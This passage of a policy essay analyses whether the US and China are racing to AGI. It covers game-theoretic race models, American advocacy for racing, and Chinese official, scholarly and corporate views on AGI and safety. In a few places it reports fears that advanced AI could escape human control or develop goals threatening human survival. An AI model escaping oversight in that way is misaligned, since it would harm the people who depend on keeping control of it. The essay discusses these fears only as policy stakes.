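In an older model, the danger comes from the winner's own AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

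Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity plays the same role as the first-mover gap in the RAND model, and a strong belief in decisive advantage would push it towards 1. It could exceed 1 for a team that would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory, but Armstrong and colleagues leave that case aside.

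Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. The two effects balance when the safety level is μ/(en), where n is the number of teams and μ is the highest capability a team can have. If μ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety.

When μ = 1, the largest possible advantage in skill counts for as much as dropping every precaution. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team then chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With the same technology but an enmity of one half, both teams choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero. Adding teams raises the risk, and with five teams at an enmity of 1 the chance of disaster is 80%.

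Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that giving teams information about capabilities increases the danger. In the two-team example with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when each team learns its own capability, and stays at 67% when they also learn each other's. At an enmity of one half, it rises from zero to 56% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if each also knows the other's. The danger increases because teams that discover they are weak, or that a rival is close behind, cut corners to compensate.

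This need not contradict RAND's advice that rivals should share information, because the two models concern different facts. A country can relax if it learns that its rival is keeping an agreement, but it may speed up if it learns that its rival is nearly as capable. Inspections could reveal both, because counting chips to check for cheating also shows how strong the other side is. Armstrong and colleagues also recognize that secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement requires.

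The models also differ on what a country gains by holding back alone. For Armstrong and colleagues, the danger depends only on the winner's precautions, so a careful team makes the world safer whenever it wins. In the RAND model, both countries suffer the full loss c if either one races, so holding back alone does not reduce the loss. Abraham and colleagues suggest a possible extension in which racing by both countries is more dangerous than racing by one. In that version, a country would reduce its loss by holding back alone.

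### Where the assumptions matter

Abraham and colleagues do not estimate A, B, x or c, and nobody has measured them. Their model can show only which disagreements matter, not whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. They also list ways the real world might differ from their assumptions.

The model treats the two countries as identical, but one might gain more from AGI than the other, or be better able to push the risks onto its rival. The United States also has a lead. A country that is far ahead might slow down and remain the likely winner, so it would lose less by holding back than the symmetrical model implies. A country's loss from holding back alone always equals the fall in its own chance of winning multiplied by its own first-mover gap.

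The model also has exactly one winner, which may overstate how much it matters to reach AGI first. If both countries reached AGI within a few weeks of each other, A and B might be almost equal. A latecomer might even do better by copying the leader's work and avoiding its mistakes, and then neither country would have a reason to race. Abraham and colleagues combine the benefits of building AGI with those of using it, but note evidence that the United States may be focusing on building the most advanced models and China on spreading them through its economy. China could therefore come second in the model's terms and still gain more.

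A two-player model also leaves out companies, which race as governments do, and other states with AI programs. With several powers, a country that fell behind one rival might be gaining on the others, so losing ground to any single rival would be less alarming.

Finally, the countries in the model agree about everything. Suppose instead that American leaders think second place is worth 0 while Chinese leaders think it is worth 60, with everything else unchanged. The United States races because it believes racing dominates. China would have preferred mutual restraint, but its best reply to a racing rival is to race. If the Chinese estimate is correct, each country ends up with 70 when it could have had 80. Disagreement about the shared risk could have the same effect.

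China might race even if it is unsure what American leaders believe. Suppose it expects them to race if they hold the winner-take-all belief and to hold back otherwise. China will hold back only if it is more than 80% confident that the US will too, so a chance of just over 20% that American leaders hold the belief is enough to make China race.

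## American strategy writing on who gets to AGI first

In the RAND model, the choice between racing and restraint depends heavily on how much a country expects second place to be worth. American writers disagree about that, though most of them talk about races and winners. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, a 2023 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, draw a distinction that helps separate these writers' claims. Some races, like a marathon, have a finish line, and whoever crosses it first wins for good. Others have no finish line, so what matters is who is ahead at the time, and a competitor that falls behind can recover. Their example of the second kind is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Either country could respond to the other's battleships by building more, and Germany lost the war that followed but tried again two decades later.

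Prasad and Welch think the AI race has no finish line, but they still call a pause dangerous. If China caught up with the United States and expected to fall behind again, its leaders might attack Taiwan while they could. Japanese leaders reasoned similarly in 1941, when they attacked the United States partly because they expected to become more dependent on it. A brief lead can therefore matter a great deal if a country uses it to do something irreversible. Prasad and Welch would accept a slowdown only if fears for human survival became overwhelming.

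### Aschenbrenner on the survival of the free world

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a much stronger claim in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay he published in June 2024. He writes that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world will be at stake (Aschenbrenner, 2024). The essay's chapter on China is titled "The Free World Must Prevail". According to a course page from Aalborg University, Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling AI more capable than people until the company fired him in April 2024, after he had raised concerns about its security.

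Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be overwhelming because he expects rapid progress after AGI. According to AI Law Wiki's *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that AGI will take over AI research and produce vastly superhuman systems about a year later. Those systems would then compress a century of scientific discovery, including discoveries useful in war, into a decade.

Aschenbrenner illustrates the military advantage with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with better technology routed a large Iraqi army in about a hundred hours of ground fighting. The example supports his claim about battles better than his claim about survival, since Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years. His argument that the advantage would be permanent is more political. He fears that a Chinese government with superintelligence could establish a totalitarian world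 order that nobody could overthrow.

Aschenbrenner calls the control of AI systems much smarter than people an unsolved problem, and says failure "could easily be catastrophic". In the RAND model's terms, he thinks both the first-mover gap and the shared risk are very large. He concludes that the United States should build a "healthy lead" rather than slow down now, and that it could later use part of that lead for safety. He also wants the laboratories to guard their secrets far better so that China can't steal the lead.

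### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, proposed a similar idea. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report, it asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

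The commissioners define AGI as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half describes something close to superintelligence, so their program aims at a more powerful technology than people usually mean by AGI.

The commissioners' claim about the stakes is milder than their proposal. They write that whichever country leads in key technologies, particularly those that reward the first mover, "will tip the balance of power in its favor" and profit far into the century. These technologies include quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries as well as AI. The commissioners say China already has a clear advantage in batteries, but they don't treat the United States as permanently beaten, so they presumably think a country can recover a lost lead. The Manhattan Project is also an awkward model for seeking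 permanent victory, since the nuclear monopoly it produced lasted four years.

The recommendation gives no conditions under which the program should slow down. When Axios (2025) asked about people losing control of AGI, Commissioner Michael Kuiken said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government, and added that there were "definitely risks along the way". His preference is reasonable if somebody is going to control AGI, but Axios had asked about the possibility that nobody would. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, did not object to some regulation, but said he would worry more if the United States were complacent while China surged ahead.

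According to Tong's Reuters report, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, commissioner Jacob Helberg argued that, historically, the first countries to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the balance of power. The freelance journalist behind the Obsolete newsletter objected in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence".

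### The AI Action Plan and "whoever wins AI, wins"

The Trump administration released "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" on July 23, 2025. It opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI and argues, in a passage quoted by Asia Times, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. An ecosystem here means the chips, models, applications and customers that depend on one another, and the largest one today may not be the largest in ten years.

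Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* reports that Trump, in a statement accompanying the plan, said the United States must "achieve and maintain" unchallenged technological dominance. The word "maintain" implies that the lead could be lost after it is won. The plan compares AI to the space race. The first Moon landing gave that race a finish line of sorts, but the Soviet Union remained a nuclear superpower for two decades after losing.

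A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations" that hinder American leadership.

Amodei had just published his essay urging the industry to pace itself when Trump played down such calls on September 13, 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he repeated the line in capital letters on social media. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports.

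Trump's slogan leaves unclear what the winner gains. In earlier remarks transcribed by the media archive Grabien, he called AI bigger than the internet and perhaps the biggest thing in hundreds of years, but how much AI matters is a separate question from how much it matters to come first. In another post, he attributed the backlash against AI to America's large lead and ended with "Don't kill the Golden Goose!", according to Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*. But if the lead is as large as he thinks, the United States would be less likely to lose first place because of a short delay.

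| Text | Size of the advantage | Duration | Use | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and Welch | An economic and military edge | Reversible | China might attack Taiwan | Dangerous, unless survival is at risk |
| Aschenbrenner | Decisive | Possibly permanent if China wins | China would impose its rule | Only later, from a healthy lead |
| USCC | Enough to tip the balance of power | Decades | China might weaken deterrence in the Pacific | No provision for it |
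| AI Action Plan | Broad economic and military benefits | Must be maintained | The leader sets standards | Opposed |
| Trump's slogan | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Opposed |

Of these, only Aschenbrenner clearly claims that the first country to build AGI could win for good. The others make the much more believable claim that being ahead matters, yet they still oppose slowing down. Persuading American officials that AGI would bring no permanent victory might therefore not be enough to win their support for a pause. It would remove the argument that any delay could be fatal, but officials could still object that a pause would lose American companies business or tempt China to attack Taiwan. A government can weigh those losses against the risk of an accident.

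### From existential-risk research to the White House

The idea that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage reached Washington partly through people who had studied how AI might destroy humanity. Yi-Ling Lu describes how this happened in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). Much of the article comes from *When the chips are down* (April 2026), a paper Lu wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim.

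Lu dates the American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Contractors and officials who took up the theme mostly talked about ordinary economic and military strength. Meanwhile, Bostrom and other researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were studying existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

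One of the institute's researchers, Jason Matheny, later worked at the National Security Commission on AI. In 2021 the commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment and five times as much Pentagon spending on AI. Lu cites a WIRED report that traces the chip controls of October 2022 to a small group that included Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Members of the group had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, and at the White House science office. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies.

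According to the technology analyst Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), researchers who feared that anyone might misuse advanced AI had noticed that computing power was practical to restrict. Triolo argues that their worry narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022, then combined with officials' interest in "choke points", technologies that a rival needs and cannot easily make.

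According to Lu, three more ideas spread in policy circles after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022: AGI would come soon, it would come suddenly, and the first country to reach it would gain lasting dominance. Together they make a strong case for keeping chips from China. If AGI were decades away, China would have time to build its own chip industry. If AGI came gradually, the country behind could copy the leader. And if being first brought no lasting dominance, delaying China by a few years would matter much less.

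These ideas cannot fully explain the first chip controls, which came a month before ChatGPT's release. Triolo says officials justified those controls largely by the military uses of chips, such as modeling weapons on supercomputers. Belief in a decisive advantage better explains why the policy later hardened. In January 2025 Axios reported, in a passage Lu quotes, that every background conversation with Biden's top officials came back to China.

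The Trump administration still treated AI as a race but was divided about AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, said that winning meant the world would run on American technology instead of China's. By that definition, selling chips to China could count as winning, whereas many Biden officials thought it would help a rival reach AGI.

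### Commercial motives and security motives

Lu and colleagues argue that technology companies spread the story of an AI race because it served their interests. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The New Yorker reported that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

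Companies have since cited competition with China to oppose specific laws and seek specific favors. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would let China take the lead. OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules for training data. Anthropic's submission also pointed to China's efforts to build powerful AI, and Google's described a global competition whose outcome would depend on policy, as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). In the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, industry witnesses linked unrestricted development to American values before several senators did the same, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026).

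Aschenbrenner also had money at stake, since he founded an AGI-focused investment firm that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. But he set it up around the time he published his essay, and people often invest in what they already believe. Lu accepts that some advocates are sincere. Lu's own publication, Transformer, is also connected to the story, as the article discloses, because its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

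Officials had security reasons of their own. A literature review by He and Heeks on an "AI cold war" found that the main driver was officials and commentators who saw AI as key to national security. It also records the criticism that the cold war story benefits technology firms and defense contractors. The chip controls are good evidence for the security explanation, because they hurt some of the most powerful companies in the industry. Triolo puts the cost of disruption at hundreds of billions of dollars. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls "misguided" and said America wins by sharing its technology.

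Commercial interest explains why companies prefer different versions of the race better than it explains the government's concern. Chip sellers want a race for customers, which they can win by exporting. Anthropic has argued for strict export controls, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Neither motive is evidence about whether AGI would bring a decisive advantage.

### Americans who reject the single race

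Triolo thinks Washington has organized its policy around a hypothetical advantage whose timing is speculative. He and the entrepreneur Alvin Graylin concluded that an AI arms race would have no winner and already has many losers. Triolo worries most about safety, because he doubts that any global guardrails can work without China's government and companies. He notes that Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Triolo proposes cooperating with China on safety, which could include slowing down but does not depend on it.

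Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Jim Mitre of RAND describe several overlapping races instead of one. In their view, a country could lead in building models but trail in using them in factories or armed forces, and reaching AGI first would not decide everything.

Other writers think that spreading a technology through an economy matters more than inventing it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that great powers rise by harnessing general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, change many industries at once. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Lu quotes, sees Chinese developers competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, while American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers in pursuit of AGI.

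On this view, a pause in training frontier models would do less harm, because hospitals, factories and armies could use the time to adopt existing models. But David Sacks, who also puts diffusion first, celebrated the repeal of Biden's AI rules. A government that measures victory by market share may resist any rule that slows sales, even one that would do little harm to its position in a race to AGI.

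Writers also disagree about who is racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the current race to AGI is mainly among companies based in the United States. If that is right, an agreement among those companies would remove much of the pressure to hurry, and the US government could encourage one without waiting for China.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept that superintelligence could give one state a decisive advantage, but they oppose racing for it. They point out that at most one country can win and that it might not be the United States. They recommend that Washington improve AI safety, alone and with others, and avoid provoking China into a race it does not yet appear determined to run.

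American language about dominance may make it harder to argue for AI safety in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line about global dominance had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

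## Chinese commentary on AGI and the American race

If Chinese leaders think that whoever builds AGI first wins permanently, they have a strong reason to race whatever the United States does. Otherwise, their pace may depend mostly on what they expect Americans to do. Their public statements are most of the available evidence of what they think, and how much weight to give a Chinese text on AI depends on who wrote it. National plans set priorities for officials. State newspapers defend the government's position, though they also publish outside writers. Scholars can propose ideas that the government has not adopted, and company founders are often addressing investors.

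### Leaders and ministries

China's AI policy is mostly about using AI. The government's biggest recent policy, the "AI+" plan, aims to bring AI into manufacturing, scientific research and other fields. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks Xi Jinping sees AI as a way to help a huge number of industries, while Americans ask whether each development brings AGI closer. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, similarly told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want a powerful general-purpose technology and are not aiming at AGI.

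AGI has nevertheless entered official policy. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, the government said it would "explore pathways toward the development of" AGI, as translated by Qian in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, and Qian thinks that was a safe reading when the government used it in 2017. It is a poor reading now, because the new plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models. Still, "explore" sets no date or target, and the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "AGI-pilled" is Silicon Valley slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will transform the world.

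China's leaders have heard from scientists who take AGI seriously, though they may not have been persuaded. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed a study session that Xi chaired for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group. Zheng's idea of AGI includes machines that can cope with physical surroundings and human society, not just software that processes data.

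Chinese officials think AI matters a great deal to national power. Yin Hejun, the science minister, has described it as the largest variable in reshaping national competitiveness and the new focus of competition between great powers. His view is closer to the USCC's, that AI could tip the balance of power, than to Aschenbrenner's, that AI could settle it permanently.

When Chinese leaders discuss the dangers of very advanced AI, they usually mean loss of control or social disorder. In July 2026 Xi told China's main AI conference that AI must always remain under human control, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also quotes him on the need to "forestall loss of control". MIRI was collecting encouraging statements, so the memo is better evidence of what Chinese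 leaders have said than of how much it matters to them. In September the government published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework warned that AI shows a "self-accelerating trend" and that people should watch whether this could exceed human control, according to a column in the Indian newspaper Mint.

In an essay of September 13, 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, worried most about deepfakes and influence operations that could disturb social stability, then about cyberattacks, according to Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China*. In her account, he did not mention human extinction or treat AGI as a prize. A security minister who believed that an American AGI could soon disarm China would have good reason to discuss it, though perhaps not in public.

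### State media

*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, has moved towards discussing extreme risk from AI. In July 2026 it ran *让技术永远成为人的工具* (Wen, 2026), a commentary published under a pen name on keeping technology a human tool, which called AI a "strategic technology" leading a new industrial transformation. In November the journal warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The warning may reflect only the journal's own view, and the article did not call for slowing down.

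The clearest argument for restraint came in February 2026, when People's Daily (2026), the party's newspaper, interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng said people must avoid an AI "arms race". He said that building the first superintelligence might not require international cooperation, but making it safe for everybody would. He thought it better to slow down slightly and lay a solid foundation for safety than to rush. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the interview in English with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry".

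Zeng is a scientist and his views don't commit the government, but party editors chose to print them and then offer them to foreign readers. The interviewer said that some developed countries had the accelerator to the floor, and Zeng placed a particular duty on developed countries with advanced technology. A Chinese reader could agree with the whole interview and conclude that the Americans should slow down. *People's Daily* later interviewed Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University specialist in AI governance, about the risks of AI and China's responsibility. The newsletter Pekingnology translated the conversation.

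State media also object to the idea of a race. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the magazine *Beijing Review*, Liang (2026) asked whether the leading powers could compete without their rivalry hardening into "domination or permanent confrontation". *Beijing Review* publishes in English for foreign readers, so the article is better evidence of how Beijing wants to appear than of what its leaders tell one another.

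### Scholars

Su and Jia (2025), two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, criticize the nuclear analogy behind much American writing on AI. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting Past the Trap of the Nuclear Technology Analogy"), they identify two errors. The first is to treat AI and nuclear weapons as the same sort of disruptive technology, which hides differences in how they work and how they affect the world. The second is to treat competition between the United States and China as a second Cold War, which leaves out every other country. The American atomic monopoly is the usual model for a decisive strategic advantage, so a reader who accepts the first criticism has less reason to expect AGI to produce one. Su and Jia don't deny that AI is dangerous, and they want to build cooperation on safety around AI's own characteristics.

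Scholars at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) mostly write about managing competition. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) complains that the language of "winning the AI race" dominates policy discussion in Washington. Her colleague Sun Chenghao accepts that competition has intensified but thinks cooperation can still grow, and in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) he points to the first official talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. In the June 2026 collection *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun writes about enlarging the "cake" of cooperation, and Lu Chuanying compares the Chinese and American paths to AGI, which, if they do differ, make it harder to say who is ahead.

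These scholars are unusually accustomed to American readers. According to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), the center has held 14 rounds of talks with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. Foreigners therefore hear much more from the Chinese experts most interested in talking to them than from those advising the army.

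Liu Chong directs a research center at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. At the end of September 2026 he proposed that China and the United States develop a common language for AI risk and a minimum system for managing it that would survive even if their rivalry got worse. According to Choi's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean report that credits the South China Morning Post, the two countries would agree on what counts as dangerous autonomy in an AI system, which kinds of model behavior are security incidents, and at what point growing risk should lead developers to slow or stop training. Neither country would have to change its industrial policy or share its models' parameters.

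Liu's proposal is relevant to a pause because its last item is to discuss when to stop training. A strategist who believed that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the others would hardly suggest this, unless he expected only the other side to stop. Liu also prefers a system that adjusts as risks change over one with fixed red lines. That is sensible when the technology changes quickly, but it would let a government avoid a binding limit. He wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, since many of their best models are closed to outsiders.

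### Company founders

Chinese founders speak much more boldly than officials about AGI. Jamestown Foundation (2025) quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, as calling AGI "a certainty" and saying that the ultimate goal is artificial superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2025 that his company was betting on three paths to AGI: mathematics and code, natural language, and multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text). According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 shows that Liang is devoted to building AGI. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", while Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

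Some of this is marketing. Qian notes that Z.ai's chief executive described the company's route to AGI just before it went public. But she finds similar ideas among founders, academics and state-backed scientists, which is hard to explain by marketing alone. Many of them think AGI will need to learn from the physical world. A robot or other machine would act, observe what happened, and use the result to improve the model that controls it. Wu makes a similar argument, saying that written data can teach an AI only what people have already expressed.

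A loop of this kind would probably be slow, because robots can't be copied as cheaply as software and physical tests take time. A slow loop would make a decisive advantage less likely, since rivals could see progress and copy it. The theory also suits China, which has fewer advanced chips than the United States but far more manufacturing. Qian suspects that the theory and these circumstances have shaped each other. American Affairs reports that supporters of the theory tend to doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, but that the most influential Chinese view is simply that AI resembles electricity. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, is among those who would rather apply AI to practical problems.

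Wanting to build AGI is different from believing that the first country to build it will dominate the rest. Wu and Liang have said they want to build it, but neither remark was about world power. Chinese companies have also released many of their strongest models for anyone to download, which would be odd if they expected the technology to give its owner lasting control. That practice could change, since Reuters reported in July 2026 that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, on which the winner-take-all argument mostly depends.

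### Beijing's answer to a slowdown

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for both pacing AI development and keeping advanced chips from China. Chinese officials responded within two days. Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI and said it was packed with provisions for containing China, according to the Los Angeles Times.

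The Commerce Ministry accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry" in response to a separate claim by American security agencies that Chinese developers were improperly extracting capabilities from American models, a practice known as distillation. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry called the essay itself further proof that the US sought "technological hegemony in AI". Stan points out that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy.

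Global Times also interviewed three researchers. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on technology policy, said that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar, observed that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". American critics have likewise complained that the race narrative serves the companies that promote it.

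Even someone who thinks Amodei is sincere can easily follow the reasoning behind these reactions. China is behind, and if both countries slow down while the United States keeps China from buying the best chips, an agreement meant to make everybody safer would probably also keep China behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on safety would look like if one partner is denied the computing power to work at the frontier. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News, in *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, that the Chinese government sees calls to slow down as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance".

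The RAND model can show how much difference this makes. In the earlier example, where second place was worth 60, each country expected 80 if both held back and 70 if both raced. Suppose China thinks it would have an even chance in a race, but only a 30% chance of coming first under an agreement designed to preserve the American lead. Its expected payoff from the agreement falls to 72, which is only 2 more than from racing, and a small doubt about whether the Americans would comply could outweigh that. If China thought second place was worth nothing, it would reject the agreement, because it would expect 30 from the agreement and 40 from racing.

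China may also judge its chances in a race to be no better than 30%, given the shortage of chips. Racing would then be worth only 62, and the agreement would be as attractive as before. The more Chinese leaders believe they can catch up, the less they would like a slowdown that preserves the American lead.

China's leaders can therefore resist a pause without believing that AGI would bring permanent victory. They need only expect the United States to use a lead to keep Chinese companies out of markets and away from key technologies, as it is already trying to do with chips. The scholars who objected to Amodei's terms also want to cooperate on safety. Less than two weeks before Amodei published, Xiao (2026) argued in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that dialogue could manage shared risks without ending strategic competition.

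Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the dangers that Americans were debating, and said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to experience them too. This is a strange reason to hurry, since companies can learn from others' accidents, but it suggests that some Chinese executives regard a slowdown as a matter for whoever is ahead. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who thinks Chinese companies care more about AGI than most observers believe, told Thompson that they see themselves as fast followers and expect to benefit from American work on alignment and security.

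### Is China racing to AGI?

CNAS considers four interpretations of events in China to judge whether and how far the country is pursuing AGI, and describes China's approach as "a messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and may never become one.

In April 2025, the newsletter ChinaTalk published *An anon asks the question*, which set out the disagreement as a debate between an imaginary Believer and Skeptic. They argue over whether policymakers were committed to AGI, whether the leading laboratories thought it feasible and near, whether investors were funding it, and whether DeepSeek's success was a turning point. The Believer begins with the leadership's decade of heavy investment in AI. That investment shows a commitment to AI but not necessarily to AGI, since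 a government could spend as much on AI to improve its factories and hospitals.

The answers have shifted since then, though not all in one direction. The Believer can now cite the wording of the Five-Year Plan and many more founders who talk about AGI, but spending still favors the Skeptic. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone had announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, and argues that Chinese companies are "playing a different game". Thompson reports that China is well behind in computing power and data centers. But American export controls limit China's supply of chips, so its low spending on computing may be due as much to what it can buy as to how much computing it wants.

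Other analysts think Americans underestimate Chinese ambitions. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes top state-funded institutes that are exploring alternatives to large language models as a route to AGI, so looking only at chatbots would miss some of the work. The Jamestown Foundation argues that the party and state now see general intelligence as both attainable and necessary. It points to a system where the government builds computing centers and funds research while companies turn the results into products. It also cites Wu's remark about superintelligence, but this is weaker evidence because Wu heads Alibaba and doesn't speak for the Politburo. State research funding is better evidence, though it could also pay for ordinary AI.

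Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of Lu's co-authors on the American race story, titled an earlier paper on the subject *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. There is no good public evidence that Beijing is running a crash program to seize a permanent advantage, so "fiction" is a fair description of that claim. The broader claim that China is pursuing AGI is no longer fiction, because several Chinese companies say they are pursuing it and the government has included the term in a national plan.

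### What public sources cannot show

Chinese developers can work on self-improving AI without announcing it. Qian's best example is the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory that said in 2025 that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days and fed records of its own work back into training. MiniMax, which has a reputation for caring only about products, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither mentioned recursive self-improvement. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything, since any company would like to automate its programming. She argues that analysts who search Chinese documents for the words Americans use will miss some of the work that worries Americans.

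A secret government program would be harder still to detect. Officials running one would leave it out of plans and speeches, so the published record would look much the same whether or not it existed. The absence of evidence therefore can't rule out a program or support a claim that there is one. The prospect of American intervention could also give China a reason to conceal its progress. CNAS advises Washington to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

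Physical evidence is more informative than documents. A large training run needs chips, a lot of electricity and skilled engineers, and in China, companies that already complain of shortages need all three. A secret program on the scale of the American frontier would therefore have to take chips from known companies, smuggle them, or rent computing power abroad. An intelligence agency might notice any of these, but a reader of *Qiushi* would not. A smaller program built around a better algorithm could go unnoticed by both.

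## Would the first country to reach AGI gain a decisive advantage?

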